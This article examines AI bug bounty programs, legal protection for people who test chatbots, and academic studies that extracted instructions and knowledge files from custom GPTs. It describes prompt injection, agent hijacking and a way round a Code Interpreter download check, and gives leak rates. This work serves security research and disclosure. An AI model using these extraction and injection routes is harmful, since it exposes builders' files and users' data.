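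The safety bounty of March 2026 let anyone report some of these failures. OpenAI now accepts reports of an attacker's text hijacking a user's agent, and of an agent performing a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. The products covered include the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

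General jailbreaks remain excluded. OpenAI gives uncontroversial examples, such as rude language and information anyone could find with a search engine, but the exclusion is much broader. Someone with a serious jailbreak must get into an invited program or hope for an exception. OpenAI may reward an unlisted flaw if it offers a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps," so the old objection to model failures remains as a condition. SecurityWeek notes that the top reward also requires a report to recommend mitigations, which is hard for someone who cannot see the model's training or filters.

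Google makes a similar distinction. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google's program accepts an attack in which a calendar invitation makes the recipient's AI system do something the recipient did not intend. Google does not pay people for getting its model to produce forbidden content. Both companies now accept some failures of model behavior, provided the attacker and the victim are different people and the harm reaches the victim through the product. When OpenAI increased its security rewards in November 2026, Pogorelec reported no change in its treatment of jailbreaks.

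### The 50% rule

An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty. The announcement gives no minimum number of tries, so the rule is less exact than it looks.

Suppose a tester makes ten tries and five succeed. The observed rate is exactly 50%, but the true rate could be quite different, just as a fair coin often lands heads four or six times in ten. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the plausible range:

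(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of tries, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 24% to 76%. Raising n to 100 narrows it to about 40% to 60%.

Ten tries are too few to apply the rule reliably. An attack that succeeds 50% of the time would get fewer than five successes in about 38% of ten-try tests, making a valid report look invalid. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time would get at least five in about 37% of tests and seem to pass.

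Some real attacks are this close to the threshold. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking to impersonate users of ChatGPT agent and, under certain conditions, control their sessions remotely. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to Burges Salmon. Because the attack also used conventional flaws, it might have qualified for the security bounty whatever its success rate. But it would be odd for the value of such a report to depend on whether the fifth or sixth try happened to work.

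The rule is also a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is to its victims, because an attacker can often repeat it. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)^k. An attack that works 10% of the time has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

| Success rate per try | Meets the 50% rule | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries | Expected successes in 1,000 tries |
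|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 18% | 10 |
| 10% | No | 88% | 100 |
| 30% | No | 99.9% | 300 |
| 50% | Yes | More than 99.99% | 500 |

With an indirect prompt injection, repeated tries may take no work. An attacker who hides text on a web page can wait for agents to read it, and if a thousand do, an attack with a 10% success rate would hijack about a hundred of them. Treating these tries as independent is generous to the attacker, because some users' settings may make the attack impossible however often they visit the page, and OpenAI might notice the first few cases and block the rest. Real numbers could be much lower than the table suggests, but an attack that fails the rule can still be serious.

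*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the announcement's 50% threshold is far too high because a single success can do substantial damage. It also quotes more flexible wording from the program's page, where OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the tester can show that the result was not a fluke. This wording seems inconsistent with the 50% threshold, so a tester with an attack that works 20% of the time may not know which standard applies.

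One practical argument for a high threshold is that OpenAI's engineers must check that each fix worked, which takes more tests when the attack is unreliable. If an attack used to succeed half the time, five failures in a row are fairly convincing, because the unrepaired system would produce them only about 3% of the time. If it used to succeed 10% of the time, the engineers would need 33 failures in a row to be about as sure, and each try could mean running an agent through a whole task. Reports of unreliable attacks therefore take more work to investigate, and a program open to everyone will receive many of them.

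Still, the rule uses one number to decide both whether an attack is real and whether it is worth fixing. Without an attack, an agent should almost never send a user's private files to a stranger. If it does so in three of 30 tries with the attacker's text present and in none without it, chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the success rate is only 10%. OpenAI could ask for this kind of evidence, then judge how much the attack matters by the harm it would do and how easily someone could repeat it. The more flexible wording on the program's page seems to allow this.

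### The bicycle shop's reports

The failures of the bicycle shop's custom GPT fare very differently under OpenAI's rules. The delivery note that steers another customer's conversation belongs in the comparison too, since it is the kind of case for which OpenAI created the safety bounty:

| Failure | Main victim | OpenAI program | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer extracts supplier prices or the instructions | The shop | No clear place | Probably no reward |
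| A visitor gets weapon instructions | People outside the conversation | Invited biology program, if the tester and the jailbreak qualify | Excluded from both open bounties |
| The order lookup exposes OpenAI's servers | OpenAI and its customers | Security bounty | Eligible |
| A delivery note steers another customer's conversation | That customer | Safety bounty | Eligible if the harm is material and the attack is reliable enough |

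The exposed server is a bug by any definition. A tester can show which internal system they reached, and using a chatbot to send the request doesn't affect the report.

The weapon instructions count as a jailbreak, so the open bounties exclude them, even though they could do far more harm than a leaked price list. The invited biology program might cover them, but only if an accepted tester could turn the single answer into a jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's entire challenge. A customer who talks the custom GPT into promising half off has an even weaker case for a bug report, because the promise breaks a rule that OpenAI never made. The shop will have to decide whether to honor the price.

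Whether the delivery note counts as a bug depends largely on what the custom GPT can do. If it can only look up orders, a hidden command might make it give a silly answer, which is not material harm. If it could also change a delivery address or send a customer's details elsewhere, the note would be much closer to the agent hijacking that OpenAI wants reported. A tester would then have to show that the attack works reliably.

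The leaked price list is the hardest failure to classify. It looks like a security flaw because confidential information reached someone who should not have it, but the customer did not break into anyone's account. The shop gave the file to a custom GPT to use in answering customers, and the model revealed more than the shop wanted. OpenAI's safety bounty covers leaks of OpenAI's own proprietary information and does not list builders' files. The leak would probably fall under the security bounty if the tester had opened a file belonging to a private custom GPT that they had no permission to use, because OpenAI sends cases of unauthorized access there.

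The shop's owner most needs to hear about the leak, because the owner can delete the column in a minute. A bicycle shop is unlikely to have a disclosure policy, and the tester may not know whether to write to the shop or to OpenAI. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either take reports themselves and forward those about the model, or name the model's developer and direct testers to its policy. For a shop this size, an email address and a note that OpenAI runs the chatbot would be enough.

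## What may a tester do, and what protects them?

Someone has to extract supplier prices from the bicycle shop's custom GPT to discover that it leaks them. A thief could send the same messages, and nobody could tell from a log of the conversation who meant well. A tester therefore needs permission before starting and has to follow its conditions until the company has dealt with the report.

### Where the permission comes from

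OpenAI's permission to test its products is on its bug bounty page, which a newcomer has to reach through two other documents. On a help page, OpenAI directs testers to its disclosure policy to learn how to request authorization. In that policy, last updated in November 2025, it refers them to the bounty page for the detailed rules.

OpenAI can revise that page, so a tester should rely only on the version in force on the day of the test. The July 2024 version is no longer current, but it shows how such rules fit together, and much of it is probably still in force. The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 follows the security bounty's rules, with several additions, according to SecurityWeek.

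In 2024 OpenAI authorized anyone who complied with its policy to test its products, so outsiders did not need individual written permission. Invited testers sign a separate agreement with its own conditions.

The permission covered only the systems that OpenAI listed. In 2024, the rules used "out of scope" in two senses that a tester could easily confuse. Testers had to leave out-of-scope servers alone, and anyone who attacked one could expect neither payment nor protection. Jailbreaks were out of scope only in the sense that OpenAI would not pay for them. It still promised safe harbor for research on model behavior that followed the policy, so someone who jailbroke ChatGPT under those terms could expect protection.

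### Accounts and other people's data

Testers could use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorized otherwise. A tester who suspects that one customer can read another's files can still check by opening two accounts, putting a harmless file in one and trying to read it from the other. If that works, the tester has proved the flaw without exposing anyone else's data.

OpenAI also told testers not to violate anyone's privacy, disrupt its systems, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. A tester who accidentally came across a stranger's data or OpenAI's confidential information had to stop, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy of the data.

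Suppose the bicycle shop's order lookup returns a stranger's name and address. Trying ten more order numbers would show how serious the flaw is, but it would also expose ten more customers. The tester should report the first case and let the shop use its order records to work out how many others are affected. Anthropic's disclosure policy set a similar limit. Testers could do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability existed, and could not copy data out or delete it, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

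When a chatbot outputs a stranger's name and address, the tester may not know whether the person exists, because a language model can invent convincing details. The tester could find out only by looking the person up, which would be a further intrusion. It is safer to assume the data is real and let the company check it against its records.

### Confidentiality until release

OpenAI expected testers to keep the details of a flaw secret until its security team authorized their release. It aimed to do so within 90 days of receiving the report, but a tester who had heard nothing by then still had no permission to publish. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing. That leaves open what happens if the two sides cannot agree on a date.

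A tester also could not use a report as leverage. OpenAI denied safe harbor to anyone who used threats or extortion, and its current disclosure policy still requires people to share incident reports unconditionally. Threatening to publish unless paid is obviously extortion, but setting a fixed publication date is harder to judge. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days before it publishes, and many security researchers consider this responsible. But under OpenAI's 2024 rules, a tester who published on such a schedule without OpenAI's agreement would have broken the confidentiality rule.

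### Conflicts with the terms of service

OpenAI's ordinary terms of use forbid customers to bypass its safety measures, which is often what a tester is trying to do. Under the 2024 rules, testers had to follow the bounty policy and any other relevant agreement, but the bounty policy took precedence where the two conflicted, so the terms of use did not prohibit a test that the policy permitted.

OpenAI can waive only its own terms. Its products increasingly connect to other companies' services, often through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI's safety bounty requires anyone testing for MCP risks to comply with any third party's terms of service. If those terms prohibit security testing, a tester who attacks the third party's service breaks OpenAI's rules as well, and may lose OpenAI's protection.

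### What safe harbor promises

OpenAI based its 2024 policy on disclose.io, a project that publishes standard terms for companies to adapt. A company that uses such terms usually declares that research within its rules is authorized under anti-hacking laws. It promises not to sue over accidental violations made in good faith, and it waives any terms of service that would prevent the research. If somebody else sues the tester, the company will confirm that the tester followed its policy.

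The declaration of authorization may protect a tester more than the promise not to sue. Hacking laws mostly punish access without permission, so a tester who has the owner's permission may not have broken the law. This helps even against prosecutors, whom the company does not control. A prosecutor could still argue that the tester went beyond what the rules allowed, and a court would not have to accept the company's opinion on that.

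Safe harbor doesn't bind third parties either. If a test of ChatGPT damages the bicycle shop's order system, the shop can sue the tester no matter what OpenAI has promised. A company also can't give permission for a crime, so a tester who gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children may have broken the law even if the bounty's rules seemed to allow the test.

The company also usually decides whether a tester acted in good faith, and it may not be impartial. In February 2024, *The New York Times* was suing OpenAI over copyright and had obtained copies of its own articles by prompting ChatGPT. OpenAI told a federal court that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. A lot of money was at stake, and OpenAI might never describe a bounty participant that way, but the case shows that a company and a tester can disagree about whether the same prompts are research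 or hacking.

A promise not to sue may also not protect the tester's account. An automated filter can suspend it for repeated attempts to get forbidden answers before anyone asks why the tester made them. An academic halfway through a study is more likely to lose access this way than to be sued.

### Testing someone else's custom GPT

Most rules for testers assume that one company owns the whole product. A custom GPT has at least two parties behind it, and often a third, so a tester may need permission from each of them:

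| What the test touches | Who can permit it | What that permission does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, its model and the servers that call actions | OpenAI | The outside service that receives the call |
| Instructions and knowledge files | The builder | Attacks on OpenAI's servers or safeguards |
| The service behind an action | Whoever operates it | Attacks on OpenAI's servers or safeguards |
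| Other customers' records | Normally nobody the tester can ask | – |

Files like the bicycle shop's price list are stored on OpenAI's machines, but they surely belong to somebody else, and OpenAI told testers not to access other people's data. On a strict reading, a tester who deliberately extracts the list breaks the rules, and one who gets it by accident must stop and report it. The hidden instructions are usually less sensitive, but the shop wrote them too. A builder who publishes a custom GPT invites people to use it, not to copy everything inside it, and OpenAI has made no clear exception for GPTs that anyone can open.

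This reading would make large surveys almost impossible, because a researcher testing thousands of custom GPTs can hardly ask every builder for permission. One can reasonably argue that such surveys do more good than harm if the researcher stores little and publishes no builder's material. But that argument doesn't replace the builders' consent, and a researcher who relies on it takes a risk that an ordinary bounty participant does not.

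To test a single custom GPT, a tester can ask its owner for permission. The shop's owner could agree in writing to a test of the instructions and the price list on certain dates, and name someone to call if anything goes wrong. The owner could not permit the tester to get weapon instructions out of the model, because the safeguards against that belong to OpenAI.

Testing the order system may require another agreement. If the shop runs the system on its own server, the owner's consent may be enough. But many small shops rent such systems from a software company, which may prohibit security tests because other shops use the same servers. The owner may not know this, so the tester should ask who operates the system before testing it. Existing orders belong to real customers, so the tester should place an order of their own and look up only that one.

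For a tester interested in OpenAI's part of the product, the safest choice is often to build a separate custom GPT instead of testing the shop's. It can use invented prices and an action that calls the tester's own server. A weakness in how OpenAI handles files or actions should appear there too, and nobody else's data is at risk. Testing the separate GPT won't reveal whether the shop has left a supplier column in its spreadsheet, and only the shop can authorize someone to check that.

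### The law in the United States

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding one's authorized access. It also covers deliberate damage and lets victims sue in some circumstances.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even if his department forbade using it for that purpose. The test was whether that part of the computer was off limits to him, which the Court compared to a gate being either up or down.

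It's hard to say where the gate is in a custom GPT. Anyone may talk to the bicycle shop's chatbot, and the chatbot can read the entire price list. The only thing keeping a customer from the supplier column may be an instruction to the model to keep it private. That instruction could count as a weak gate or as no gate at all. The Court did not decide whether a barrier must be technical or whether a written rule is enough, so the precedent does not settle the matter.

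Testers have more protection from a policy that the Justice Department adopted in May 2022. It directs federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must test solely to find or fix a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. A person who looks for flaws to extort money does not qualify. The policy is only guidance to the department's own lawyers, and a later administration could withdraw it. State prosecutors do not have to follow it, and it does not prevent a company from suing.

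The policy is also about security flaws, so it is unclear how much AI testing it covers. Checking whether a prompt injection can steal a customer's data is clearly security research, but checking whether a recruitment chatbot favors men may not be. HackerOne pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. In January 2026 its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

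Copyright law is another possible obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already covers security research. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another for testing AI for bias and other harmful behavior. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the request.

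The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them. The refusal was less damaging to testers than it sounds, because a company can suspend an account without relying on copyright law, and an exemption would not have required it to restore one. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

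Bills on advanced AI in several states do little for testers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds that none of the ten has a safe harbor for security research done with the help of AI. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, but they could affect research indirectly. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. A cautious developer might respond by blocking security questions in general, including those from someone testing a system with its owner's permission.

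### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and contains no defense for good-faith research. Access is authorized if someone entitled to control it has consented, so a tester who follows OpenAI's rules should be safe when testing OpenAI's systems. The tester is at risk on systems whose owner has not consented, such as the one a custom GPT's action connects to.

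Campaigners have been trying to change the Act since 2020. The CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) argues that the Act inadvertently criminalizes vulnerability research. In November 2020, CyberUp found that 80% of security professionals feared prosecution for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. The figure is not strong evidence because it comes from the campaign itself, and it measures fear rather than prosecutions, but fear alone may stop someone from testing.

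In December 2025 Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised a statutory defense (one written into law). In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause requiring the government to review the need for such a defense within a year (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The government announced plans to amend the Act in May 2026, but The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that most researchers would be no better protected than before. According to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan*, the defense would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, researchers would have to stop when they found a flaw, and only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council could use it.

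The government repeated its promise of a legal defense on December 9, 2026, in a national plan for cybersecurity. Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the plan does not specify who would qualify. No such defense is law yet, and the version reported in May would hardly help people who test chatbots. They send messages to a model and study the answers, which is not scanning in the usual sense, and many are unaccredited or not British.

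The European Union mostly leaves it to member states to decide what testers may do and what protects them. A 2013 directive requires states to punish people who intentionally break through a security measure to enter a computer system they have no right to enter, except in minor cases. NIS2, a newer cybersecurity directive, encourages but does not require states to protect researchers from prosecution and lawsuits.

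In 2023, Belgium introduced the broadest early protection for testers, which applies even without the system owner's permission. Testers must have no harmful intent, do no more than necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity center, and get the center's consent before publishing. Portugal introduced a similar exemption in December 2025. Testing that is protected in Belgium may still lead to charges in a neighboring country. It may also be hard to know in advance which country's law applies to a chatbot, since its servers could be anywhere.

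The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has added some protection for testers of the most advanced models since 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for their testing or findings. The evaluators must avoid deliberate harm and follow the company's disclosure rules. The company normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than most bounty hunters get, but the companies set the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

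### The case for a wider safe harbor

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent testing. In the accompanying paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that security researchers had gained legal protection and agreed norms over many years, while people who studied bias, misinformation or dangerous answers had very little of either.

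Klyman and colleagues described the consequences in a memo for Congress three months later. Companies assure the public that their models are safe, based on their own tests, which nobody outside can repeat. Anyone who tries to check these claims needs an account, which the company can take away. Much of the published research therefore comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess, while thousands of other researchers may be unwilling to take the risk.

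The memo reports that companies offered independent safety researchers no legal protection. That claim was too sweeping by July 2024 at the latest, when OpenAI's bounty rules promised safe harbor for research on model behavior. But the promise covered only researchers who OpenAI judged had followed the rules, and the argument about accounts did not depend on that promise.

There was already evidence that testers could lose their accounts. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described in January 2024 how Midjourney banned him, then banned him again when he opened a new account. Southen lost access to the product, without any court involvement, because he had shown people something they had good reason to know.

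Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. The first is a legal promise by a company not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted disclosure rules. The second, which they call a technical safe harbor, protects the researcher's account from suspension. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to include AI platforms in a proposed safe harbor for research on social media. They also wanted the Defense Department's bug bounty for AI models, which covered only security flaws, to accept reports of unsafe behavior.

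Companies worry that the wrong people would claim these protections. Someone who wants instructions for a bomb can say they are doing research, and the company cannot tell whether that is true. Klyman and colleagues reply that safe harbor would protect only people who follow strict rules, and that hostile governments will look for the flaws anyway. They go too far when they claim that more safety testing adds no risk, because the more people obtain dangerous biological answers, the more likely one of them is to lose or misuse the text. This is a reason for special rules about biology, but it has little bearing on a study of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

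The worry that misusers will pose as testers applies much more to protection from account suspension than to protection from lawsuits. A legal safe harbor normally matters after the test, when the company can look at what a person did with the answers and whether they reported the flaw. An impostor who reported nothing and sold the jailbreak would have no protection. Suspensions happen during the test, when a misuser and a tester may look exactly alike, so a company that suspends neither gives the misuser more time.

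Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways around this. Companies could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers and authorize their accounts in advance. Or they could keep suspending accounts but let researchers appeal to an independent reviewer, who would judge whether the work was done in good faith. Vetting gives the company more certainty, but it favors people with institutional ties, and some of the best jailbreakers have none. An appeal is open to everyone, but it may take so long that the study is ruined. A company could reasonably offer both. It has less excuse for withholding the legal promise, which is a small commitment and still lets it pursue people who break the rules.

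According to Klyman and colleagues, some companies support the idea, but their lawyers are often reluctant to promise anything the law does not require, and several companies said they would not change their policies until the government forced them to.

### HackerOne's framework

To make such promises easier for companies to give, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026, a standard set of terms that its customers can adopt. It supplements the similar terms HackerOne introduced in 2022 for ordinary security research. The new terms also cover AI safety and other unintended behavior, so a tester does not have to prove that a strange answer is a security flaw.

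A company that adopts the terms agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and to take no legal action over it. It also grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would interfere with the research, and supports researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. This support goes beyond a promise not to sue, but the announcement does not define it, and it could range from writing a letter to providing a lawyer. The announced commitments also do not include the account vetting or independent appeals that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

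The terms apply only to AI systems the adopting company owns or controls. If the bicycle shop adopted them, they would presumably cover its instructions, its files and any order system it runs itself. They could not cover OpenAI's model, which a tester would still need OpenAI's permission to test.

Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's report on it named a company that had adopted the terms. HackerOne listed Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense only as users of its platform. Companies that adopt the terms can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so testers can look for one before they start. OpenAI runs its bounties through Bugcrowd, where testers have to rely on OpenAI's own rules.

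## What have researchers found in custom GPTs?

Academic researchers have tested thousands of custom GPTs that other people built. Most revealed their instructions, and many leaked their knowledge files. Published leak rates are often above 90%, but they depend heavily on which custom GPTs the researchers chose and what they counted as a leak.

### Asking custom GPTs for their secrets

*OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (The Decoder, 2023) reported on November 10, four days after custom GPTs launched, that people could get a GPT's files just by asking. By November 14, OpenAI was warning builders who uploaded files that conversations might include the files' contents, and that users could download the files if Code Interpreter, the tool ChatGPT uses to run code and analyze data, was on. OpenAI had made no other comment, so The Decoder could not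 say whether the downloads were a bug or a feature.

Later that month, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 216 custom GPTs in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*. OpenAI had made 16 of them, and the other 200 came from an online directory. The researchers made up to three attempts on each GPT and counted a success if any attempt worked. They extracted the instructions of 210 (97.2%) and files from all 24 that had any. Code Interpreter was off in all six GPTs whose instructions they failed to extract.

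Yu and colleagues also found that OpenAI's servers gave out file names, file sizes and the design of actions in reply to direct requests, without any conversation. They told OpenAI before publishing, and OpenAI closed this direct access. They report no change in what custom GPTs revealed in conversation. They deleted the extracted material after the experiment, but the safeguards they list do not include asking the builders for permission.

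The names of a custom GPT's knowledge files are much easier to extract than their contents. In February 2024, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, tried to extract the settings of the 10,000 most used custom GPTs, of which 7,706 were still available. They obtained the instructions of 89.8% of those. Of the 2,638 with knowledge files, they obtained the file names from 88% but the contents from only 12.7%. They attributed the lower figure to unexplained problems in OpenAI's systems.

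Zhang and colleagues then tested the 500 most popular custom GPTs every week from March to August 2024. Their success rate at extracting instructions dropped by more than 10% at the start of this period, perhaps because builders had begun to protect their GPTs. The researchers also found over 705 custom GPTs with nearly identical names and descriptions, which they took as a sign of plagiarism. Leaked instructions would make copying easier, but anyone can copy a name and description without a leak.

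For *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (May 2024), Su, Zhao and colleagues tested 1,000 custom GPTs, chosen because they had features the researchers considered risky, such as running code and handling files. Their automated tests extracted instructions from 920 and knowledge files from 412, and got 773 to produce content that OpenAI's safeguards should block. The 412 file leaks are hard to interpret because Su and colleagues do not say how many of the 1,000 had files to leak. Their printed example of leaked instructions contains only OpenAI's standard text for ChatGPT, so some of the 920 leaks may have exposed nothing written by a GPT's builder.

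The paper mentions no report to OpenAI. Its ethics note says that the work raises no ethical issues and involves no sensitive user data. That claim is surprising, because the researchers extracted files from hundreds of strangers' custom GPTs, apparently without asking them.

A year later, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, took a random 5% sample from a list of 349,000 custom GPTs and could still open 14,904 of those sampled. Their counts for each category add up to only about 4,650 tested for leaks, although they present the study as an analysis of all 14,904. Of those tested, 92.9% revealed their instructions. Most of the untested custom GPTs were in two catch-all categories, from which they tested 200 each.

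Ogundoyin and colleagues also tried six ways of getting harmful or forbidden output. About 91% of the custom GPTs wrote a phishing email, and in the main categories only 20 resisted every attack. The researchers say in their introduction that 31.36% failed all seven tests, but according to their detailed results, 31.36% failed six and only 2.47% failed all seven.

The researchers conclude that customizing a model tends to make it less safe, because fewer of the same attacks worked on OpenAI's plain models. The comparison is weak because plain ChatGPT has no builder's instructions to leak, and most of the plain models were newer than the ones the custom GPTs apparently ran on. The researchers identified a custom GPT's model by asking it, and such answers can be wrong. Three of the seven attacks worked on plain GPT-4, the nearest match.

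### Five routes to a knowledge file

These studies mostly tested custom GPTs by asking them questions. In *When GPT Spills the Tea* (June 2025), Shen, Shen and colleagues examined them as web applications, in which files pass between OpenAI's databases, its servers and the user's browser. A file can leak at any of these points even if the model never mentions it.

In July 2024, the researchers collected the store's records, or metadata, for 651,022 custom GPTs by searching the store for the 10,000 most common English words. About 24% of the custom GPTs had knowledge files, with an average of four each, and PDFs were by far the most common type. Because OpenAI limits how many messages an account can send, the researchers could not talk to every custom GPT, so they picked the 1,000 most used and another 500 at random. Of these, 1,466 were accessible. The conversations produced 1,466 responses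 and 11,820 data flows, which are the structured messages that pass between OpenAI's server and the user's browser.

Shen and colleagues found five ways information about knowledge files leaked: through the metadata, the start of a conversation, file search, Code Interpreter and the model's answers.

On the first three routes, OpenAI's servers sent the user's browser data that it didn't need and that ChatGPT didn't display. The metadata included the number and type of a custom GPT's files. At the start of a conversation, the server also sent the files' titles and sizes. When a custom GPT searched its files for an answer, the data could include the full text of a file, even if the answer used only one sentence of it or none. This affected 55.3% of the files in the custom GPTs the researchers tested.

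Code Interpreter exposed the original files. The tool works in a sandbox, where it keeps a copy of each knowledge file. OpenAI had set up an access check so that only the builder could download these files, but the researchers found a simple way around it. They tried it on 450 custom GPTs with knowledge files:

| Code Interpreter | Custom GPTs tested | Custom GPTs that leaked original files | Files downloaded |
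|---|---|---|---|
| On | 296 | 284 (95.95%) | 1,177 of 1,266 |
| Off | 154 | 0 | 0 of 587 |

Of the 12 GPTs that did not leak, six had a technical fault that prevented all downloads, even of files that users had uploaded themselves. The other six had instructions telling the model not to share files, which stopped the downloads, but the researchers could still read contents of the files through file search.

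The access check may have made some builders less careful. In 2023 OpenAI had warned builders that users could download files when the tool was on. A builder who later tested this from an ordinary account would have seen the download fail and might have concluded that the files were safe.

Earlier researchers had mainly used the last route, the model's own answers. Shen and colleagues could check its reliability because they already had the real file titles from the data flows. When they asked custom GPTs to list their files, the titles were 84% accurate with Code Interpreter on and 65% with it off. Some custom GPTs left files out, and others invented them. Researchers who count every plausible file name as a leak will therefore count some files that do not exist.

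Two of the researchers reviewed 566 of the leaked PDFs and classified 163 (28.8%) as infringing copyright because they carried an explicit notice forbidding reproduction. The 163 included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, and training material for certification exams that cost more than $2,000. Some builders may have had permission to use such files. Those who did not were partly responsible for a leak that harmed the publishers.

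Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report, but they do not mention a fix. Their institution's ethics board had approved the study. They discarded personal information before storing the data, and nobody outside the team reviewed the files. They do not say that they asked any builders for consent.

### The most popular custom GPTs

In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (December 2025), Wu, Wu and Zheng tested the top-ranked custom GPTs in each category of the store. These ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the paper's percentages imply that there were 96. One basic request extracted the instructions of 80.2% of them, including every one in the category for ChatGPT's own custom GPTs.

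The researchers then tried twelve published attack methods on the 19 custom GPTs that had refused. Three of the methods, including one of the best-known jailbreaks, never worked. The most effective method extracted the instructions from 16 of the GPTs. OpenAI had apparently trained its models to resist familiar attacks, but this gave little protection against less familiar ones.

Wu and colleagues asked custom GPTs for details of their tools or knowledge files, and every one supplied them. The result for files comes from just five custom GPTs, one of which had 17 of the 24 files. The researchers also tried to make custom GPTs misuse their tools, for instance to produce a violent image. Direct requests worked in 33% to 48% of cases, depending on the tool. Requests planted in outside material or an uploaded file worked in more than 90% of cases on average. However, in these tests the researchers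 told the custom GPT to follow the planted text, which the victim of a real indirect prompt injection would rarely do.

Their ethics section says that the tests harmed neither the store nor its users. It does not mention telling OpenAI about the leaks or getting the builders' consent, even though the researchers used leaked material to build working copies of some custom GPTs.

### How reliable are the figures?

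The studies chose their samples in very different ways:

| Study | Custom GPTs tested | How the researchers chose them | Revealed instructions | Leaked files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, November 2023 | 216 | 16 by OpenAI, 200 from a directory | 97.2% | 24 of 24 with files |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2024 | 7,706 | Most used | 89.8% | 12.7% of those with files |
| Su and colleagues, May 2024 | 1,000 | Risky features | 92.0% | 41.2% of all tested |
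| Ogundoyin and colleagues, May 2025 | About 4,650 | Mostly at random | 92.9% | Not tested |
| Shen and colleagues, June 2025 | 450 | At random, from those with files | Not tested | 95.95% with Code Interpreter on, none with it off |
| Wu and colleagues, December 2025 | 96 | Top-ranked | 80.2% | All 5 with files |

The fall to 80.2% could reflect better models, more careful builders, or both. The last sample is the only one limited to the very top of the store, and the weekly tests in 2024 had already suggested that popular custom GPTs were becoming harder to extract from. Nobody has tested the same custom GPTs on old and new models to separate the two explanations.

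The 95.95% rate for downloads (284 of 296) is compatible with a true rate of about 93% to 98% by the Wilson formula, but it applies only to custom GPTs that have knowledge files and use Code Interpreter. Shen and colleagues estimate that 79,838 custom GPTs, about 12% of those in their metadata, were at risk of leaking original files.

Even this estimate is rough. According to the metadata, 54% of custom GPTs with files had Code Interpreter on, compared with 66% of the 450 tested. That difference is too large to be chance if the sample was random. Perhaps builders changed their settings between July 2024 and the test, or the sample included too many popular custom GPTs. Either way, the basic finding holds, because nearly every custom GPT leaked with the tool on and none did with it off.

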